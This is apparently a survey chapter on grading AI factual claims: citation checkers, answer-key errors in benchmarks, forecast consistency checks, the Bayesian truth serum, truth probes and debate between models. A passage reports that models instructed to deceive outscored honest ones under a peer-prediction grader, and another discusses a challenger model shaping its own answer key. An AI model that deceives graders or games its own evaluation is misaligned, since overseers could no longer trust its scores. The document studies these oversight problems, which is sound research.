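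Checkers then make their own mistakes when they search. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three people with full internet access to judge 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's automatic checker agreed with the majority on 70% of the claims, and SAFE agreed on 84%. FActScore did worse mainly because it uses a single Wikipedia page. SAFE runs five searches per claim, and each answer takes almost half an hour and costs 49 cents to check. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search only if that fails, agreed with people on 89%. More searching did not help SAFE, partly because the extra results were often duplicates or misleading fragments of pages.

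Claims in biographies are easy to check because a single sentence on a single page often settles them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro et al., 2026) tested checkers on "deep research" reports, which AI agents write after searching the web and combining many documents. SAFE judged 56% of the sentences correctly and accepted only 41% of the supported ones, because it usually marked a sentence unsupported when its search failed. A new checker, DeepFact-Eval, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83% accuracy with the same underlying model.

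The published figures imply that SAFE accepted roughly a fifth of the unsupported sentences, and DeepFact-Eval between a fifth and a quarter. They also imply that a supported sentence was about twice as likely as an unsupported one to pass SAFE, and about four times as likely to pass DeepFact-Eval. Nearly all of this improvement came from accepting more of the supported sentences, since DeepFact-Eval was no better than SAFE at rejecting unsupported ones.

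### Supported is not the same as true

A source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one, so there are four combinations:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The cited page gives the correct dates. | The film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia agreed, but he won one. |
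| **The source does not support it** | Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The checker looked only at the page on the actor Lanny Flaherty. | Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year. According to Wikipedia, he was Pitcher of the Week. |

Zhao and colleagues report that FActScore wrongly rejected the claim about Hackford. The claims about Nadiadwala and Hacker come from a sample of 30 PerplexityAI errors in Min and colleagues' study. Min and colleagues' annotators rejected the claim about *Kick* because a table elsewhere in Wikipedia listed only one award. A checker that had retrieved only the mistaken sentence would have accepted the claim.

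Min and colleagues say that they measure support by a given source, not truth. They also assume that the source does not contradict itself, but Wikipedia contradicted itself about *Kick*. Other evaluations do not clearly separate support from truth. *DRBench* (2025), a test of research agents for businesses, labels any finding without a citation "unfactual", so Harrison's correct age would get that label if the model left out the link. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives each claim 1, 0 or −1 according to how fully the cited source supports it, and calls the result factuality. A company may have good reasons to insist on citations, but neither score shows how many of the claims are true.

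Even measuring support takes more than one number. *DeepTRACE* (2025) gives an example of an answer with seven citations, four of them accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The pages the system found support the answer's statements in ten places, and the answer cites only four of these, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A statement may therefore be well supported by one page even though its citation points to another.

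### How often citations support the answer

AI answers often cite sources that do not fully support them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of seven language models answering medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The figure for whole answers is higher because an answer with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. For example, if an answer contains seven statements, each with an independent 10% chance of lacking support, there is a 52% chance that at least one does.

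The largest recent measurement concerns AI Overviews, Google's summaries above its search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted about 3,600 health questions in September 2026 and collected 24,060 statements from the overviews. About half of the statements had a checkable citation, and an automatic classifier, HallOumi, classified 47.1% of those as supported. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

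HallOumi was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, human coders found 67 supported and HallOumi 54. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67, or 76%, and 3 of the other 33, or 9%. If s is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should pass 0.76s + 0.09(1 − s) of them. Setting this equal to the observed 0.471 gives

$$s=\frac{0.471-0.09}{0.76-0.09}\approx 0.57,$$

which matches the corrected estimate of 56.7% that Agnoli and colleagues report. Because the correction rests on only 100 statements, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 69%. A further fifth of all the statements were factual claims with no citation at all.

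The rate of unsupported claims also depends on the questions. Agnoli and colleagues cite a study of simpler, non-medical searches in which only 11% of claims lacked support, though that study used a different checker.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between the accuracy of the overviews and the quality of their citations. They had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The correlation between that score and the share of supported statements was 0.01, and overviews without any citations did as well as the rest. However, 89% of the points that overviews lost for accuracy were for omissions, which a citation check cannot detect. The study therefore shows that an answer with good citations can still be poor, but not whether supported statements are likelier to be true than unsupported ones. Physicians had named a specific wrong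 or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

A similar comparison for news is inconclusive. According to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its responses and was right in 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85% and was right in 94%. Across all six models, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few models.

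How models produce citations may partly explain this. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2026 study by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's system may likewise write an answer first and then look for matching pages, though their data cannot confirm it.

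### When the source is poor evidence

Suppose the citation does support the claim. The grader still has to decide how much the source is worth.

A source may be out of date, but dates alone do not settle which source to believe. SciFact, a set of scientific claims with verdicts based on paper abstracts, marks as true the claim that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract behind that verdict supports the claim. DeepFact-Eval rejected it, and the experts who reviewed the disagreement pointed to a 2024 study that followed patients for longer and found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. But the newer study counted a wider range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so the older claim about serious events could still be true.

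Pages also copy errors from each other. In 2008 an American student, as a joke, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers repeated the nickname, and the article later cited one of them as its source. An automatic checker would have found several pages that agreed, but they all went back to the student, so together they were no stronger evidence than a single page.

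A grader can look for signs of copying, such as identical wording or the same odd mistake, and can follow references back to the original record. Following references helps even when the source is a research paper. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on testing models for false statements, reports that language models generated the questions in OpenAI's test SimpleQA. An AI answer that repeated this and cited the paper would pass a citation check. But according to OpenAI's own paper, human trainers wrote the questions, and ChatGPT only screened them and tidied the language.

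A checker may test a model's claim against a page that the same model wrote. If a model invents a date and a website publishes the model's article, a checker may later retrieve that article as evidence for the date. The match doesn't support the date, because the page and the claim came from the same model. Searching only pages older than the model avoids this problem but rules out checking claims about recent events. Liu and colleagues store complete web pages with their benchmark so that every later evaluation uses the same evidence. A stored collection also excludes pages that models write afterwards, but it goes out of date.

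Finally, competent people disagree on verdicts. Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 3,000 verdicts by physicians and found that it agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.71 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). Huang and colleagues mark a claim "inconclusive" if the evidence conflicts and nothing resolves it. When they score checkers, however, they combine "inconclusive" with "contradictory", so disputed and refuted claims are treated the same.

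### Questions with one undisputed answer

Short questions avoid many of these difficulties. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. One trainer wrote each question and its answer and linked to a supporting page. Another trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and their sources included at least two different websites. Each question also had to be answerable at the end of 2023 and have an answer that would not change, and at least one of four OpenAI models had to get it wrong.

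To estimate how many answer keys were wrong, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Half of those were mistakes by the grader or the trainer. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, an error rate of about 3%. In one case, history.com and Wikipedia gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

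This method catches a wrong answer key only if the third trainer disagrees with it, so an error stays if all three trainers read the same mistaken page. This could happen because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and the required second website may have taken its facts from Wikipedia. Models also train on Wikipedia, so a model that had learned one of its errors would match the key. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) goes further and requires Wikipedia to support every answer in its set of short questions. This makes sense for measuring what a model remembers from training, but models can also remember errors.

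*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the SimpleQA set to 1,000 questions. The team made most of the cuts to remove near-duplicates (119 questions asked when Colombian towns were founded), respect publishers' restrictions on their pages, or balance the topics. When 1,218 questions remained, the team compared sources for them and removed 145, or 12%, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. It also corrected some answer keys.

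The 12% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 3%, because sources can conflict even when the answer key is right. The earlier filtering had also favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, which raises the share of wrong answer keys, as in Humanity's Last Exam. Still, the difference suggests that 3% understates the error rate for the hard questions.

Haas and colleagues also changed how close a number has to be to the reference answer to count as correct. Counts up to 50 must usually be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and those above 10,000 by about 5%. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and a model that answered 8,333 now gets credit. These ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same questions from 56.5% to 58.4%. They keep correct answers from being rejected when sources round differently, but they also let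 some wrong answers pass. For example, the range for a question about "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 allows an error of more than 100,000.

Grading is very reliable when each question has only one undisputed answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 of their automatic grader's verdicts and disagreed with two. That reliability does not extend to the questions they had to exclude. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are correct. They also had to exclude questions whose answers change and questions about causes that historians dispute. Most of what people ask a research assistant falls into one of these groups.

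Short questions also miss errors that appear only in long answers. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5% of the claims were correct in biographies of about 100 words, compared with 90.5% in those of about 500 words. Their experiments suggest that the model used its most reliable facts first and then ran out of them.

### Letting a model challenge the key

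Deep research reports have no undisputed short answers, so Huang and colleagues asked experts to judge their sentences. The experts were PhD students who had published papers on the topics, and each chose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid 143 sentences with known answers among the rest, including 120 they had altered to be wrong. The unassisted experts judged only 60.8% of these correctly.

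An expert who rejected everything would have scored 84%, so the experts were clearly accepting too much. The figures imply they accepted between 28% and 47% of the altered sentences. They may well have been more accurate on ordinary sentences, most of which were sound. Checking one difficult claim can also take hours, and each report had 40 to check. Even so, an answer key that experts wrote under these conditions would have contained many false acceptances.

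Huang and colleagues' remedy is a procedure called audit-then-score:

1. A model, the challenger, gives its own verdict on every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor compares these with the reasons behind the existing verdict and accepts the challenge if they are stronger.
4. The key changes accordingly, and only then does the challenger receive a score.

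The same experts acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. Their accuracy on the hidden sentences rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and then 90.9%. The first round suggests that they did not improve just by looking at the sentences again. They corrected 32 of the 40 sentences that only the challenger had judged correctly, but none of the 16 that both they and the challenger had gotten wrong.

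One objection is that a system should not be able to influence its own grade. Only disagreements are audited, as in the AI review of FrontierMath's answer key, so the challenger's score can rise but not fall.

This effect can be measured on the hidden sentences because their correct answers do not depend on the audit. In the first round, the challenger was right about 73% of them. It would have scored 56% against the experts' original verdicts and 81% against the audited ones, so the audit replaced a grade that was 17 points too low with one that was 8 points too high. Experts wrongly gave in to the challenger on 4 of the 143 sentences, but the shared errors that nobody challenged added four times as many undeserved points.

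The objection also applies to DeepFact-Eval's own results. Two versions of it were the challengers in the later rounds, so the finished key, on which it came first, includes revisions it proposed. Its lead is probably real, since no rival did better on the hidden sentences, but the margin may be inflated. Huang and colleagues' estimate for SciFact has a similar bias. They raised DeepFact-Eval's accuracy there from 84.6% to 94.7% after reviewing the 29 claims on which it disagreed with the dataset, but not the 159 on which it agreed. They also counted the model as right in all 12 cases where the abstract did not back the dataset's verdict, although that alone does not show the model's verdict was correct.

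Freezing the key would make the experts' mistakes permanent, and the first-round figures show that it would not make the key neutral. Huang and colleagues use less drastic safeguards. They number each version of the key so that models can be compared on the same one, and they keep testing the auditors with hidden sentences. They also plan a new expert review whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. A benchmark could go further by scoring each model only on revisions that other models proposed, and by auditing a random sample of the claims on which model and key agree.

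These safeguards will matter more as people do less of the auditing. Huang and colleagues intend to leave most future audits to AI agents. In their trials, having one agent audit another's verdicts always improved them. But two of their three agents ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, and an auditor with the same blind spots as the challenger will tend to accept its mistakes.

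## Judging uncheckable claims by consistency and later outcomes

For some claims, a grader has no answer key, proof or source to consult at the time of grading. Four kinds are common:

- Forecasts, such as "the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2030".
- Unproved conjectures, such as the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.
- Claims about past events that left no record, such as the time of day when George Harrison wrote most of *Wonderwall Music*.
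- Disputed scientific claims, where competent researchers read the same studies differently.

The grader can still look for indirect evidence in how well a model's answers fit together, how its earlier forecasts turned out, whether others agree with it, and what happens inside it. (Another option is to have models argue opposite sides before a judge.)

### Contradictions between answers

Suppose a model, in separate conversations, gives a probability of 0.7 that the institute will award the prize by the end of 2030 and 0.5 that it will not. The two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Whatever the right probability p is, the errors in the two answers total at least 0.2:

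$$|0.7-p|+|0.5-(1-p)| = |0.7-p|+|p-0.5| \ge 0.2$$

Someone who paid those prices for two tickets, each worth $1 if its statement came true, would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the institute did.

The contradiction shows that there is an error but not where it is. The right value could be 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1, and if it is 0.1, both answers are far off. Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate either. For a claim and its negation, 0.99 and 0.01 pass the check, but so do 0.01 and 0.99, and at least one of those pairs must be badly wrong.

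Consistency checks also work for conjectures. If infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, then infinitely many pairs differ by at most 4, so a model should not give the second claim a lower probability than the first. But full consistency is impossible in mathematics. Probability theory requires every consequence of the axioms to have probability 1, so if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, giving it a probability of 0.95 is inconsistent with the axioms. Because provability is undecidable, a grader can only test logical relations that somebody has noticed.

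*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed such tests for systems whose correctness people cannot easily measure, including strong chess programs and forecasters. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, then applied ten of them to a range of language models. They measured a contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model. For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, this is

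$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right),$$

which is zero when p + q = 1. They counted a violation from 0.01 upwards, about the value for the pair 0.5 and 0.6. The pair 0.7 and 0.5 gives 0.043. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of the negation checks:

| Check | Condition | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
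| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same claim, same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

(The left figure in each pair is for questions from forecasting sites and the right one for questions written from news articles. The correlations compare different models.)

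Models that contradicted themselves more tended to forecast worse. This relationship was clearest for conditional probabilities, but it was reversed for the negation check on the news questions. Across all ten checks, the correlation between contradictions and forecasting error was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of only 0.38 and 0.55 with forecasting error. Contradictions therefore predicted forecasting error somewhat better than exam results did, at least for this small group of models from 2024.

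Consistency becomes an unreliable guide to accuracy once someone deliberately removes the contradictions. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks. The adjusted forecasts passed those checks more often, but they did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. Answering 50% to every question would also pass several of the ten checks.

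Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news searches. Its average squared error on negation pairs was 0.047, which is equivalent to the two probabilities missing a total of 1 by about 0.2, as in the prize example. Having an untrained language model reconcile the related forecasts eliminated every violation of the kinds tested but raised forecasting error by 4%. For example, replacing 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.6 and 0.4 makes the pair consistent, but if the institute awards the prize, the forecast for the original question is now further from the truth.

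Yuan and colleagues did better by training a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers. The model reduced contradictions by 82–90% and forecasting error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, it reduced error by only 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the evidence in the reasoning and not from consistency alone. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster reduced error by 6.6%.

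### The Brier score and calibration

A forecast eventually gets a direct check, but the outcome is yes or no and the forecast is a probability. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but states r expects a score of

$$\begin{aligned}E &= p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2\\ &= (r-p)^2+p(1-p).\end{aligned}$$

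The term p(1 − p) does not depend on r, and $(r-p)^2$ is smallest when r = p, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper. A forecaster who believes 0.7 would expect an error of 0.42 from saying 0.7 but 0.30 from saying 1, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

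Because of the p(1 − p) term, scores on different questions are also not comparable. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on questions where the probability is 50%, but about 0.02 where it is 2%.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they state. A grader can treat a calibrated model's "90%" as a prior of 90% for claims like those on which its calibration was measured. But a calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. Suppose 30% of the questions in a set turn out yes. A forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between the questions. Another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the questions and 10% on the rest, and the answers turn out yes at those rates. This forecaster is also calibrated, and their forecasts match the overall rate (0.25 × 90% + 0.75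 × 10% = 30%), but they have a better Brier score, 0.09 instead of 0.21.

### AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

ForecastBench is a regularly updated benchmark of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports early ForecastBench results from 2024. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.096 (lower is better), and the general public scored 0.121. Leading models scored about 0.136, or 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. A model that can see the crowd's forecast may be copying it, so 0.136 is the better measure of its own skill.

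*Pro Forecasters Crush Bots* reports that people still clearly beat AI systems in a live tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in early 2025. By November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that its developers found statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. On three sets of questions, the superforecasters had scored between 0.074 and 0.115 (lower is better), while the best previous language-model system had scored between 0.107 and 0.145. The developers reported this result about their own system, and they call ForecastBench relatively easy. There could also be a real difference too small for the test to detect.

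In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) had ten AI assistants predict the whole 2026 football World Cup before it began, so the answers could not have been in their training data. GPT-5.5 Thinking won with 744 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 717, and was the only one to correctly pick Spain as champion. Shianifar and Faiud warn that such a ranking depends heavily on the scoring rules. One correct guess about the champion is also weak evidence of skill, since ten assistants were guessing and one could have been right by luck.

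Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) used a more informative design in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. Four models gave probabilities for each of the 104 matches and placed virtual bets, with the betting market's odds as a human baseline. But even 104 forecasts can be too few to rank forecasters reliably. If yes-or-no questions each have a true probability of 0.6, then after 104 questions a forecaster who always says 0.5 still has about a one in six chance of a better Brier score than one who always says 0.6. The expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 400 questions.

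### Delay and the choice of questions

Grades that depend on outcomes can come too late to be useful. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve no later than 2028, but by then the models they tested will be of little interest to anyone choosing a forecaster. So they used the questions to build 3,000 consistency checks that a grader can score immediately.

A quicker method is to ask a model about past events that happened after its training data ended. This works only if the model gets no information about the outcome. Yuan and colleagues used questions from after GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff and limited its news searches to articles published before each question.

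Evaluators who want results soon have to choose questions that resolve soon, and this can bias the grades. For example, suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen within ten years, and half of the events will happen, evenly spread over the decade. After one year, five questions have resolved yes and none has resolved no, because a question can't resolve no until the ten years are over. A forecaster who said 50% every time is right about the set as a whole but scores 0.25 on those five questions. One who said 100% every time scores a perfect 0 on them, although the same answers will score 0.5 once all the questions have resolved.

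To avoid this, an evaluator can select questions by the date they were due to resolve. Paleka and colleagues kept only those forecasting-site questions that were due to resolve in their test period and did resolve in it. Their news questions were also biased toward yes, because a question written from an article about an event usually has that answer. They had a model swap the people or places in some of these questions to produce more that resolve no.

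Finally, a question can be graded by its outcome only if someone can recognise that outcome. "Will the institute award the prize by the end of 2030?" meets this condition, but "Will mathematicians come to understand the proof?" may not. A model's good record on questions with clear outcomes is some evidence about its judgement on disputed science or unrecorded events, but nobody can measure how well the record predicts that judgement.

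### Agreement and the Bayesian truth serum

If no later outcome will settle a claim, a grader can ask several models and accept the most common answer. But models often share errors, as they do when they act as judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

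In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed asking respondents for more than their answers. In his Bayesian truth serum, each respondent also predicts how the others will answer. The respondent's own answer k then earns

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k},$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of respondents who gave that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. An answer pays if it is more common than people expected. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

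Suppose half of all claims of some kind are true, 80% of respondents believe such a claim when it is true, and 60% believe it when it is false. Everyone knows these figures. By Bayes' rule, someone who believes the claim should predict that 71% of people believe it, and someone who doubts it should predict 67%. If the claim is false, 40% will doubt it, but people will have predicted only about 30%. Doubt is surprisingly common, which shows that the claim is false even though most people believe it.

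Honest answers also earn more on average in this example if the others are honest and the group is large. A doubter expects to earn 0.05 by reporting doubt and to lose 0.06 by siding with the majority. A believer expects to earn 0.01 by answering honestly and to lose 0.10 by answering dishonestly.

The guarantee assumes that respondents start from the same prior, that they form their opinions independently given how common each opinion is, and that each person's opinion changes what they expect others to think. Even then, the serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, which may be false. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, accept this limit when they use the serum to train a model not to give in to users. The model's accuracy under pressure on true-or-false questions rose from 80% to 93%, but this kind of reward cannot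 correct a belief that was wrong from the start.

The method fails when models share an error. If a misconception in the training data leads 80% of models to accept a claim whether it is true or false, the answers and predictions are the same in both cases, so no formula can determine from them whether the claim is true.

In human groups, choosing the surprisingly common answer reduced errors by 21.3% compared with majority voting on questions such as state capitals and medical diagnoses, according to MIT News. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit with language models in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They collected 125 answers per question from five open models and combined them by five rules, including majority voting and Prelec's method, but no rule consistently beat a single answer.

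Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was only 5.7%, and the opposite of the answer chosen by Prelec's method was right 80% of the time. But the exam's organisers had admitted only questions that leading models failed, so shared errors were to be expected. On forecasting questions, no rule did better than chance, possibly because the models knew too little about the events for any vote to help. A more telling experiment gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was right, so shared knowledge cannot explain why some pairs of models agreed well above chance, by as much as 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

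Agreement between models is better evidence of correctness when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models chose among 12 solutions written by another model. On one benchmark, their consensus picked a correct answer for 56.7% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for the solution-writing model's most frequent answer. The paper's tests include AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Two models that fail independently will seldom give the same wrong number, but if both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they always give the same answer.

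### Peer prediction without a vote

Votes require short answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, grade whole written answers by how well they help to predict one another. A small model, the expert, estimates how likely participant t's answer is, first without participant s's answer and then with it. Participant s earns

$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t),$$

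added up over the other answers and over all the experts. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often foresee the mistakes of those who do not, while a misleading answer makes the expert's predictions worse. If everyone starts from the same prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays better. With different priors, a large and varied group makes this approximately true. The theorems do not cover participants who collude.

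The scores followed accuracy closely in some subjects but not in others. Comparing averages over domains, Qiu and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. So the method did worst on isolated facts that a grader cannot work out by reasoning.

Another experiment tested groups of four participants, some instructed to deceive. With one of the experts, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the group was deceptive. Scoring with a smaller expert was more resistant to deception. Honest models that share a misconception might have the same effect, because their wrong answers also help predict each other.

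### Looking inside the model

A model may represent a claim as true internally even when its output says otherwise. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for such a representation without any labelled answers:

1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
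2. Run the model on both and record its activations, the numbers it computes at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "No" statements. This removes the difference that comes only from the words "Yes" and "No".
4. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to turn the activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two statements are true. Training minimises the average of

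$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The left-hand term applies the negation check inside the model. The other term penalises the probe for answering 0.5 to everything. The loss is 0.29 for the pair 0.7 and 0.5, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and only 0.0025 for 0.95 and 0.05. The pair 0.05 and 0.95 has the same low loss, so the method finds a line with truth at one end, but someone needs other information to identify which end.

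The main objection is that truth is not the only feature that behaves this way. For example, a probe would have zero loss if it gave the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 when the question has an even number of letters, and otherwise gave that probability to the "No" statement. A more realistic example is a probe that tracks popular opinion. It would also have a low loss, because most people who accept a statement reject its negation, but it would be wrong about every common misconception. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left once the yes/no wording is removed, and cites 2023 work showing that it may not be.

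More logical constraints would only partly help. Requiring the probe to respect "and", "or" and implication would exclude the letter count, but a person with coherent false beliefs would satisfy these rules.

More recent methods look for a whole set of labels that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label a set of questions and corrects any logical contradictions among the labels. It then trains the model on some of the labelled questions, has it relabel the others, and repeats. The labels that remain are those the model can predict from the rest. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this kind have matched training on true labels. The paper attributes this to a pretrained model already favouring labellings that resemble the data it learned from, which keeps it from fitting arbitrary ones.

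This is better evidence than a probe's low loss because it compares the result with true answers, but people can make that comparison only on tasks where they have those answers. Related misconceptions that are common in the training data are also easy to predict from one another, so a set of labels that included all of them could be as coherent as the correct set.

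## Judging claims through debate between models

A grader who cannot check a claim as a whole may still be able to check one step of the argument for it, but must know which step to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes leaving that choice to two AI systems. One argues for the claim and the other against it, each is rewarded only for winning, and a person or a weaker model decides who has won.

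### A debate about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round Alice must split her claim in two, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

1. Alice says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7. Bob disputes the three.
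2. Alice says that there is one prime from 9 to 12 and there are two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice says that there is one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes the one in 15–16.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob disputes 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge has done four additions and tested one number. If a total is wrong, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must also be wrong, so a Bob who knows the right counts can follow the error down to a single number. If Alice had given the correct total, six, she could have given correct counts at every step, and Bob would have lost. Nobody could test every number up to 2¹⁰⁰, but the judge would need only 100 additions and one test to judge a claim about them.

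The judge never checked the claim that there are four primes from 1 to 8, and accepted it only because Bob had every reason to object and didn't. If both debaters wrongly believe that 91 is prime, neither will object and the judge will accept the error.

### What a weak judge can decide in theory

Complexity theory makes the idea precise for a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This judge can decide problems in the class P without help. If one helper supplies a short proof, the judge can also confirm correct "yes" answers to problems in NP. For example, the factors 89 and 97 prove that 8,633 is not prime.

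An opponent extends the judge's reach further. Write H for the judge and q for the claim. Alice can win a debate if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\ H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1,$$

which means that she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has an answer, and so on until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include counting primes exactly and working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. It contains no undecidable problems, so debate does not help with those.

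In an interactive proof, a judge can settle the same class of problems with a single helper, called the prover, by asking random questions. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look the same to him, and a prover says that they have different colours. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. A prover who sees a difference can always tell whether the judge swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the prover has to guess, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs with a polynomial-time judge also cover exactly the problems in PSPACE. His method turns the question into equations between polynomials, and there is no obvious way to do the same for a question about history, whereas debate can at least be tried in ordinary language.

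A judge can decide a debate without reading all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debate can solve a problem, it can do so with the judge reading only about log n places in the transcript, where n is the size of the problem. Doubling the size adds only a fixed number of places.

### Errors that nobody can locate

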